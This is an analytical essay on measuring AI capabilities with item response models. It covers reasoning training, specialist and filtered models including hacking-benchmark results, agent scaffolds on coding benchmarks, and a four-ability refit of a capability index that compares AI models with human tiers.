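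Switching thinking on and off measures the effect of thinking, which is only part of the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Zhao and colleagues argue that thinking can help a model use facts it has stored but can't supply one it never learned, which is a reason to expect recall to lag. Once thinking was on, letting the models think longer mostly added little accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its scores barely changed.

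However, part of the lag may come from what developers chose to train. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by just over 1% on two sets of trivia questions. It did not improve the model's maths, presumably because training had already taught it to reason well there. The effect on recall is small, but it suggests that recall could improve somewhat if developers rewarded it, which would narrow the gap.

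*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on four character-level tasks, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. This result means little because the model already scored near the maximum without thinking. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more informative because thinking lowered its palindrome score.

Differences that seem to come from item content can also come from answer format. Luo and colleagues mapped which of 1,348 language models solved which reasoning questions, and the questions about following directions formed two clusters, one of 145 questions with the answer "No" and one of 105 with the answer "Yes". If recall items are mostly yes-or-no questions and multi-step items ask for a number, a gap between scores on the two may partly reflect a habit of saying yes. When Luo and colleagues left out the part of each score that they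 attributed to answer preferences, two models with nearly equal totals moved hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions.

Reasoning training has also changed the trend that forecasters extend. The capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI estimates a rise of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For three of four measures of progress, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves often predicted nearly as well.

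A single straight line best fitted the remaining measure, which came from WeirdML V2, whose machine-learning tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Only about a year of WeirdML results came from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. But the other three measures lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. A skill that is harder to check may have improved more slowly than the index over the same period.

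No one appears to have published infit, outfit or lz values for both a reasoning-trained model and the same model before that training. The twenty-item example suggests that these values would be hard to interpret without the item difficulties for each type of task.

### Specialists and the average score

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, only on mathematics. One method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers to 48,000 problems. The other was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The paper tested each version on 18 benchmarks. The averages for Qwen3-14B are as follows.

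| Version of Qwen3-14B | Four maths benchmarks | Fourteen others | All eighteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before maths training | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| After imitating worked solutions | 55% | 22% | 30% |

On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the imitation-trained version's score rose from 14% to 63%. Its overall average still fell, because fourteen of the eighteen benchmarks were outside mathematics. The Rasch model ranks test-takers by total score if they have all taken the same items, so of the three versions, the one that is best at mathematics would get the lowest ability estimate. A forecaster who saw only that estimate would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

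Some of the model's losses outside maths almost certainly occurred because it gave answers in a form the grader couldn't use, not because it lost knowledge. It scored 0% on a set of science questions and 0% on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing should score about 50%. Its average on the other twelve benchmarks still fell from 38% to 26%.

Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it also left habits that lowered scores. Qwen's score for calling software tools fell from 31% to 23%. In one example, the original version made the single call that the task required, while the trained version made the same call, then invented further interaction and called the tool again, making a correct answer wrong. The drop does not show a weakness at using tools. Gemma's score on the same benchmark rose from 43% to 53% after the same training, so the side effects of maths training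 depend on the model as well as the data.

An earlier comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), also found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks much better than gains from imitation did. If that holds at larger scale, developers who rely on reinforcement learning will produce fewer extreme specialists, and a single ability number will describe their models better.

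How able a specialist looks also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's single-try success on the 2024 AIME from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 tries at each problem, the original version solved 90% of them at least once and the trained version 83%. Cheng and colleagues found that the trained version used fewer distinct methods per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, so it may have lost a few unusual approaches that occasionally worked. The AIME gap is only two problems out of thirty, and on a planning task called BoxNet the trained version was ahead at 1,024 tries, by 51% to 34%. Still, an ability estimate from single tries can rank two models differently from one that allows many, which matters when assessing the risk of cyberattacks because attackers can often try many times.

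When most items lie outside a specialist model's field, its strength in that field hardly affects its estimated ability. Suppose a test has 1,000 items of difficulty 0, and 20 of them are about hacking. A model with a general ability of 0 and a hacking ability of 3 logits would solve about 19 of the hacking items instead of 10, and its estimated ability would be 0.04. The Rasch model would then predict that it solves 51% of the hacking items, when it actually solves about 95%.

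When a model has taken only a few benchmarks, its estimated ability depends on which ones. For example, a maths specialist with an ability of 2 in maths and 0 elsewhere might take four benchmarks with equal slopes and a difficulty of 0. Its estimated ability is 0.39 if one of the four is in maths and 1.30 if three are. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an index score, and its *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field. They could also receive high scores if their developers mainly publish results from that field.

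Profiles of models tuned for cybersecurity or biology are scarcer. The most detailed public evidence on cyber skill concerns a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

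A model that had improved equally at everything would also be ahead of the cyber trend, which is based on earlier models' hacking scores, so being ahead doesn't show that a model is a cyber specialist. A person-fit analysis would compare the model's hacking results with its own results in other areas. This comparison can't be made on Epoch AI's scale for an early version of Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI gives it a cyber rating but no general one.

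Cyber skill may not be a single ability. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new weaknesses much less clear. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported a surge of discoveries, but they were also spending far more on looking. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried it and got one minor weakness and four false alarms. The residual analysis may therefore need separate groups for hacking items that supply the weakness and items that leave the model to find it.

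### Filtered training data

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

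The success rate in logits is 2.25 for the uncut version, 1.45 for the released version and −0.69 for K3. The filtering therefore lowered it by 0.8 logits, a little over a quarter of the improvement since K3. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still much better at hacking than K3. A forecaster who knew only that Moonshot had removed hacking material might have expected no progress, and would have been further from the truth than one who ignored the filtering.

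When filtering has removed a model's knowledge of a topic, its estimated general ability overstates its skill on that topic, because few of the items behind the estimate cover it. For example, a benchmark might have 5,000 equally difficult items, 20 of them about hacking, and an unfiltered model might solve 90.5% of both the hacking items and the rest. If filtering lowered the success rate on hacking items to 81%, the filtered model would get about two fewer answers right, and its estimated ability would fall by less than 0.01 logits. The item model would therefore still predict about 90% on hacking. Twenty items are too few to reveal the gap, because chance alone produces a standard error of 6.6 points. With 200 hacking items, the standard error would be about 2 points and the gap would be obvious.

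The two Moonshot models come close to an experiment that separates two abilities, because the developer deliberately changed one of those abilities. To complete the experiment, someone would also have to run both versions on general benchmarks. If the filtering also lowered coding or maths ability by 0.8 logits, the loss would be uniform, and a single-ability item model would describe it well. That seems unlikely. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, yet Moonshot places it behind the best closed models at hacking.

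Forecasters also need to decide whose capability they are estimating. General ability overstates what the released model can do, but it may be a fair guide to what Moonshot can build, since the company has already built the 90.5% version. The 81% isn't necessarily a limit for other people either, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight and they can train it further. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If the filtering applied only to that later training, the model still has what K3's base learned about software flaws, and some practice on exploit tasks might recover much of the missing 0.8 logits.

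A shortfall in hacking may come from a model's refusal to help rather than from filtering, in which case a different prompt could reveal the skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting exploits, so its results should reflect skill more than reluctance. The same check on K3.1 Pro would show whether the 81% also mainly reflects skill.

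Models that score similarly on general knowledge can also differ greatly in hacking. CAISI published these results for GPT-5, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0% | 56.2% | 42.6% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting web applications) | 65.6% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
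| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

CAISI measured GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking as half a point apart on MMLU-Pro and 33.5 points apart on Cybench. MMLU-Pro exaggerates the contrast because strong models score close together near its ceiling. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 10 points. The 33.5-point gap is too large to be chance, but gpt-oss's lead over Kimi on Cybench could easily be chance, especially as Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench. Kimi's scores alone would not show whether someone had removed its hacking knowledge.

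Biology is harder to check in this way. A broad filter that removed most text about viruses would also lower scores on ordinary biology questions, so the loss would show up in a general benchmark with enough of them. A narrow filter aimed at weapons might leave scores on all public biology questions unchanged. Only questions about weapons could then reveal the gap, and evaluators have good reason to keep those secret. A high score on a university biology exam would be weak evidence about the filtered knowledge, even if the other answers fitted the single-ability model well.

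Published fit statistics seem to be missing for filtered models, as they are for specialists tuned to cybersecurity or biology. Comparing a filtered model's average residual on the filtered subject with that of an unfiltered version would be more useful than computing infit or lz over a whole benchmark. Those whole-benchmark statistics would probably not fill the gap, because extra failures on hard items only make the answers look more regular. A developer that has trained both versions could publish the comparison without releasing any test questions.

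## Agent scaffolds on coding benchmarks

An AI agent can also gain or lose skills without any change to its language model, because its developer can change the scaffold. Scaffolds differ in their tools, their instructions, and how they handle a task that fills the context window, which is the limited text a language model can take in at once. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that required reproducing published scientific results from the original code. In a scaffold called OpenCode, GPT-5.4 solved 85% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82%. In another, CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 solved 51% and Opus 4.6 solved all of them. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting in OpenCode, but in a third scaffold the same change in effort made a difference of only one task.

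An agent's benchmark score depends on both the language model and the scaffold it runs in. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank pairs of a model and a scaffold, where a reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no relevant noise. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the language models alone. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for language models by at most 0.10, because more tasks can't average out the effect of a scaffold that happens to suit one model.

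If an analysis ignores the scaffold, the scaffold's effect can look like a skill of the language model. Suppose a language model has an ability of 0 and takes two benchmarks of difficulty 0, one in a scaffold that adds a logit and one in a scaffold that subtracts a logit. It scores 73% and 27%. An index with one ability per language model predicts 50% on both, so from the residuals the model looks good at the first benchmark's subject and bad at the second's.

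### Adding two abilities

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give the language model and the scaffold an ability each and add them:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task),

where β_task is the task's difficulty. This lets them combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, since the same language models and scaffolds often appear in different pairings. They fitted the formula to four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (fixing software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (making programs faster).

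The main test was to predict how a language model and a scaffold would perform together when the data included each of them only in other pairings. The measure was AUC, which is 1 if every success gets a higher predicted chance of success than every failure and about 0.5 if the predictions are random.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on the task, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
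| Sum of the two abilities, pairing unseen | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Separate ability for each agent, fitted to all the data | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The other two benchmarks can't be used to test the sum, because each used a single scaffold for every language model. If GSO's scaffold were bad at optimising programs, the GSO tasks would just look harder.

The sum is also hard to refute for many scaffolds. In the fit to all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared in only one agent. The ability of such a scaffold can take whatever value makes the sum match that agent's overall result, so it cannot be used to tell whether the scaffold would help other language models equally.

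In an appendix, Ge and colleagues compare the sum of model ability and scaffold ability with seven other ways of combining them. One of these, θ_model + λ_model θ_scaffold, lets some language models benefit more than others from a good scaffold. Its AUC for held-out answers on SWE-bench Verified was 0.939, the same as for the plain sum. None of the formulas lets a scaffold help on some tasks and not on others.

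### Which scaffold effects leave residuals

If the sum is correct, an agent's ability is θ_agent = θ_model + θ_scaffold, and the formula becomes

P = σ(θ_agent − β_task).

This is the Rasch model with the model-scaffold pair as the test-taker. A better scaffold is a uniform gain across items, so it raises the agent's ability and causes no misfit.

A scaffold may also suit one language model better than another. If the benefit is the same on every task, it becomes part of the ability of that model-scaffold pair and leaves no residual. It would only distort predictions for untested pairs.

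The result is different if the scaffold helps on particular tasks:

log-odds = θ_model + θ_scaffold + θ_scaffold,task − β_task.

The term θ_scaffold,task averages zero over the tasks because θ_scaffold already includes any average benefit, so a single ability can't absorb it. When θ_scaffold,task is small, the expected residual on a task is approximately P(1 − P) × θ_scaffold,task.

For example, a test might have 50 long tasks and 50 short ones, all of difficulty 0, and a language model in a plain scaffold might have an ability of 0. One new scaffold adds 1 logit on every task. Another replaces old parts of the history with summaries, which adds 1.5 logits on long tasks but subtracts 1.5 on short ones because the summaries leave out useful details.

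| Scaffold | Success on long tasks | Success on short tasks | Fitted ability | Average residual, long | Average residual, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 1 everywhere | 73% | 73% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarises history | 82% | 18% | 0 | +0.32 | −0.32 |

The summarising scaffold gets the same total score as the plain one but solves largely different tasks. If many agents in a cohort use it, the residuals on long tasks will correlate across agents, as they would if language models differed in a second ability.

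To find out whether the scaffold is responsible for misfit, an evaluator can run one language model in two scaffolds and, for each task, subtract the log-odds of success in one scaffold from the log-odds in the other. The language model's ability and the task's difficulty cancel. If the scaffolds have purely additive effects, the difference is the same on every task. The evaluator needs several runs per task, or large groups of similar tasks, to measure the difference.

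### Why a high AUC does not show good fit

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. An item model that predicted 90% success on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones would have the same AUC as one that correctly predicted 60% and 10%. Much of its AUC would also come from ranking tasks by difficulty. In the results above, predicting success from each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, gave an AUC of 0.852.

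Errors on a small group of tasks hardly affect AUC either. If cyber tasks account for 4% of the successes and 4% of the failures, only about 8% of the success-failure comparisons involve a cyber task. If the predictions for those comparisons were no better than chance, an AUC of 0.93 would drop only to about 0.90.

The upper bound of 0.949 that Ge and colleagues use comes from a model with one ability per agent and no scaffold-by-task term, so other item models might exceed it. The sum comes close to this bound, so it recovers most of what a single ability can predict, but this doesn't show that a single ability is enough.

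Even the sum's estimates of overall ability are less accurate than one would expect from the AUC. Ge and colleagues predicted the abilities of 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, with an average error of 0.79 logits. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, overestimating its ability by that much raises the predicted chance to 69%. AUC was also poor at distinguishing the formulas in the appendix. Replacing the sum with the larger of the two abilities lowered the AUC only from 0.939 to 0.937, though the two formulas describe very different agents.

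A better check of fit would compare predicted and actual success rates for each scaffold on each type of task.

### One language model in several scaffolds

Some results look like a uniform shift. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested the language model Inkling on 642 coding tasks. Inkling solved 84.1% in the Pi scaffold and 91.6% in OpenCode, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. On the 51 hard tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. In logits, the two gaps are much closer to each other, at about 0.7 on the full set and 0.9 on the hard tasks.

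The same two scaffolds differed by only 1.7 points for Kimi K3, but because that model scored close to the ceiling, the gap is still almost 0.6 logits. GLM-5.3 did about equally well with both. Each of these two gaps has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, so they are weak evidence that the benefit depends on the language model.

Other studies find that scaffolds change which tasks a model solves. Nadgir and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds they tried with it.

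Luck could explain much of this. Two independent runs with an 82.1% chance of solving each task would disagree on 11.5 tasks on average. Real reruns should agree more often, since some tasks are harder than others, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't measure this for OpenCode or CORE-Agent. They reran only agents in a different scaffold, Codex CLI. The scaffold was also not the only difference, because Opus 4.5 used extended thinking in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a similar result for five agents built on GPT-4o, which together solved 184 of 300 software issues while the best one solved 147, but five runs of a single agent would also solve more together than the best run alone.

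In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) made the missing comparison between swapping scaffolds (also called harnesses) and rerunning the same agent. They ran seven language models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% when they swapped the scaffold, 13% when they reran the same agent, and 26% when they swapped the language model.

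They also checked whether scaffolds kept winning the same tasks. In 12 cases, two scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both of two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in 7. This is the most direct evidence against a scaffold-by-task term, but it comes from only two language models, and with so few cases the true share of repeat wins could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

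Hardy and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from about 30,000 runs on their nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing and customer service. They fitted a Rasch-type model with separate terms for each source of variation and counted each effort setting as a separate language model.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (logits) |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 2.41 |
| Scaffold on particular tasks | 1.03 |
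| Language model on particular tasks | 0.88 |
| Scaffold overall | 0.79 |
| Language model overall | 0.78 |
| Language model in a particular scaffold | 0.36 |

The second row is for θ_scaffold,task, which captures what different language models have in common when they attempt the same task in the same scaffold. An increase of one standard deviation in this term raises a 50% chance of success to 74%. Random variation between reruns is unlikely to explain this effect, because the term captures what is shared across models.

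The choice of scaffolds may explain much of the disagreement with Liu and Han. On most of their benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Liu and Han compared three general coding scaffolds that people already use. Hardy and colleagues' analysis would also count a software bug that breaks one scaffold on a few tasks as a scaffold-by-task effect, even though such a bug is weak evidence about what language models can do. The scaffold-by-task effect therefore seems real for some sets of scaffolds, but its size in one set is a poor predictor of its size in another.

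Two effects in Liu and Han's data depend on which model is paired with which scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 easier tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the other scaffolds' rates. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed.

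With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks and by less than 2 on the others. A uniform shift large enough to produce the 14-point gap would have produced a gap of roughly 7 points on the easier tasks. OpenCode seems to help mainly on hard tasks, but this is the largest gap among many comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it.

In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a scaffold that shortened old results produced large gains when the context window was limited, but scores on two standard coding benchmarks were close when the window was ample. The benefit of managing context therefore depends on how much history a task creates, as in the example of the summarising scaffold.

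An average over tasks can hide such effects. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 tasks. The benefit of using the developer's scaffold did not differ detectably between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (a difference of 0.12 logits, with a standard error of 0.23). But for Claude Opus 4.8, which scaffold did better depended on which of the two types of work the task involved.

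### Language models trained with their scaffolds

Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more language models together with specialised scaffolds. A model trained with one set of tools may gain a skill it can use only with those tools. Its ability would then rise in one scaffold and stay the same in others, which the sum of the two abilities can't represent.

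*DCAS* (2026) took four small open-weight models fine-tuned for coding and tested them in four scaffolds. Each model lost performance in at least one scaffold that it had not trained with. Some of these losses occurred because two models had a context length that conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code, so their requests failed until the researchers found a workaround.

The sum can also fail without such tuning. In the same study, the untuned Qwen3-32B beat the untuned Qwen3-30B-A3B 29.0% to 25.2% in one scaffold but lost 18.4% to 27.6% in another.

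*LEGO-RL* (2026) compared a tuned model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, with the model it was built from. The tuned version scored 3.4 percentage points higher in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers used for their reported results, and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. This difference between scaffolds fits the warning but could be due to chance, since Liu and Han cite a study in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent on the same benchmark differed by up to 6 points.

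Training with many scaffolds may reduce the problem. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model's skills transfer well between scaffolds, and credits the variety of tools and formats in its training data. But one of the four tuned models in *DCAS* had also trained on varied formats and still lost performance in an unfamiliar scaffold. Developers could check whether tuning taught a broader skill or one tied to particular tools by testing each model before and after tuning, in a scaffold it trained with and in one it did not.

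## A four-ability refit of the capability index

A single ability fits the capability index data much worse after adding people than after adding another AI model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, took Ho and colleagues' data and treated published human scores as extra AI models' scores. With all 38 benchmarks, the average human came out as more capable than domain experts.

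This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense benchmarks, which are easy for people but had long been difficult for AI models. Skilled generalists, meaning highly educated people working outside their own field, had mostly taken hard science tests. A benchmark's difficulty in the index is estimated mainly from how badly AI models do on it, so the average human got a lot of credit for tasks that people find easy. After the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks, the human groups ranked in the expected order.

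Ho and colleagues had suggested a version of their index with several abilities. The Lab built one in September 2026, putting the eight benchmarks back and modeling each test-taker with four abilities.

### The formula

The test-takers are AI models and nine human tiers, which range from average humans to committees of domain experts. A test-taker's expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − c).

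Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights on them (its loadings), c is the threshold the weighted sum has to exceed, and g is the score expected from random guessing. Actual scores scatter around the predicted score, and each benchmark has its own noise level.

The Lab fixed the guessing floor g in advance, at 0.25 for a test with four options, so that a weak AI model gets no credit for lucky guesses. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below this floor. The formula can't predict a score below 25%, however low a test-taker's abilities, so it can treat the shortfall only as noise.

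All the loadings are positive, so more of any ability never lowers an expected score. This rules out some ways of defining the abilities but leaves many others. Suppose the weighted sums for two benchmarks are 2θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ + 2θ₂. An analyst could instead define the abilities as those two sums, so that each benchmark draws on just one. Neither version has negative loadings, and both make identical predictions.

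The Lab named each ability after the benchmarks that draw on it and on little else.

| Ability | Benchmarks that best define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), VPCT (physical reasoning from pictures) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP (hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry), GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro (all long tasks) |
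| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

The names of the abilities are interpretations. AI models often fail ARC puzzles because they misperceive the picture, and VPCT also uses pictures, so the ability called "fluid intelligence" may partly be visual perception.

### When one ability cannot replace another

The Lab's formula is compensatory, which means that a strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them. A non-compensatory formula multiplies a separate curve for each ability:

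P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)).

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of an equation with fractions, which a student who understands only fractions, or only equations, can't solve.

The two formulas differ most for uneven test-takers. In the table below, every weight is 1, and the bars are set so that both formulas give a 25% chance to a test-taker whose two abilities are both 0.

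| Two abilities | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 and 2 | 95% | 78% |
| 3 and −3 | 25% | 5% |

Tamano and colleagues worked out the effect of fitting the compensatory formula to data generated by the noncompensatory one. Test-takers with uneven abilities fail more often than the formula predicts, and the fit accounts for much of this by underestimating their stronger ability. It also slightly overestimates test-takers who are near average on both abilities. Earlier simulations they cite found little difference in average error between the formulas, especially when the abilities were highly correlated, so a good overall fit would not rule out the problem.

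Many test-takers in the Lab's data have uneven abilities, since many AI models are strong on science and weak on puzzles, while most people are the reverse. The Lab tried a non-compensatory version, in which strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, but it did not converge. A version in between converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. With so few scores, neither result is much evidence that abilities compensate for one another. An unaided cyberattack, for instance, plausibly needs both knowledge of software flaws and the ability to carry out a long plan. If so, the compensatory formula would overstate the chances of an AI model that had only the knowledge.

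### Two ordering assumptions

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores to estimate four abilities from. When the Lab fitted the formula without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes, so the Lab added two assumptions about order.

The first, a strict rule for people, requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The rule doesn't set the size of the gap, and the Lab left some pairs unordered, such as top performers and committees of experts.

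The second is a looser expectation that, within a series such as Claude Opus, each AI model will improve on the one before, and by more if more time has passed between releases. The scores can override this expectation.

The Lab compared the versions by leave-one-out prediction. The table gives each version's total log score relative to the final version's, with its standard error.

| Version | Sets of axes found | Log score relative to final version |
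|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four abilities, neither assumption | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Most of the improvement over one ability does not depend on the ordering assumptions, because the four-ability version is already about 890 ahead without them. The human ordering alone did not improve prediction. The gain of 107 came only with the assumption about AI releases, which lets scores from related models inform the estimates for an AI model with few scores of its own. That assumption would probably help a one-ability index too.

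These totals rely on a shortcut. Refitting the formula for every left-out score would take too long, so analysts usually reweight a single fit as though the score were missing. *Pareto k* measures whether those weights are reliable, and *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) warns that values above 0.7 may make the shortcut unreliable. The Lab's comparisons use only scores with a value below 0.7 in both versions. With all scores included, the gap between one ability and four is 1,461. Roughly a third of that gap therefore came from scores for which the shortcut is doubtful, so the Lab was right to leave them out.

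### How much of the gain comes from AI models

The gain of 1,000 shows that one ability describes people and AI models together poorly. It is much weaker evidence about how AI models differ from one another. The one-ability version was bound to do badly in this comparison because the Lab fitted it to every benchmark, including those easy for people. The Lab drops eight of these from its own single-ability index because they do not fit a single axis.

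Only 52 of the scores come from people, but a few badly predicted scores can change the total log score a lot. Suppose a human tier scores 99% on a benchmark whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 points in the middle of the scale. Under the noise distribution that Epoch AI uses for its index, the log score would be about 37 lower for a prediction of 50% than for a prediction of 95%. Twenty-seven such misses would add up to the whole 1,000. A real fit would avoid misses that large by raising the tier's ability or the benchmark's noise level, but either change makes other predictions worse, including some for AI models. But scores this influential are also likely to have a high Pareto k, so the comparison may have excluded many of them.

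Some of the gain from AI models' own scores may not reflect separate skills either. The benchmarks include GPQA Diamond and, as separate entries, its biology and chemistry questions. When the Lab leaves out an AI model's biology score, the overall GPQA score, which is based partly on the same questions, can still be in the data, and an ability devoted to GPQA will predict the missing score well. The Lab also counts each effort setting of an AI model as a separate test-taker, so when it leaves out one score, a near-copy often remains. Near-copies also make the standard error of 33 too small.

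Studies that include only AI models suggest a smaller gain. Epoch AI found only a borderline second component. In *AI Cartography*, adding a separate ability for each benchmark to a general one lowered the average error on held-out answers only from 0.23 to 0.21. Describing AI models probably takes more than one number, but I would not attribute any particular share of the 1,000 to them.

 

The Lab has published its code, so anyone could settle the question by fitting a one-ability model and a four-ability model to the AI scores alone, without the overlapping GPQA entries.

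Even that would test forecasting only if it left out whole test-takers, rather than single scores as the Lab did. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) gives real-data examples in which the two approaches can lead to very different conclusions. The Lab's list of future work includes fitting an older snapshot of the data and checking the forecasts against later releases.

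The four-ability version's predictive intervals are also too wide. If they were right, a tenth of the actual scores would fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution, but too many fall near the middle. This result is an average over all the scores, most of which belong to AI models, so it provides little evidence about whether the human tiers are in the right place.

### Two answers about people

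The Lab ran the final version ten times. All ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the tiers were on average 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities, 1.58 higher on legacy question answering and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence, and hardly changed on scientific ability. For comparison, the Lab normally includes an AI model in its forecasts only if the standard deviation of its estimated ability is below 0.33. Eighteen old or small AI models also shifted on the agentic axis, but the frontier models did not.

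The solution a run finds can depend on where it starts, so the six-to-four split does not mean that the larger group has a 60% chance of being right. The Lab's final fit also had 37 divergences (warnings that the sampling may have missed part of the distribution), all affecting one parameter for GSM8K. It would fail Epoch AI's standards for its one-ability index, which allow no divergences.

### Separate crossing dates

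The Lab forecast when AI models will pass each human tier by tracking the record score on each ability and extending it at the rate it rose over an 18-month window.

| Ability | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Past every human tier | Tiers almost unchanged |
| Agentic capabilities | Level with skilled generalists around September 2026, past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 | Past every human tier soon |
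| Fluid intelligence | Past average humans, level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average humans |

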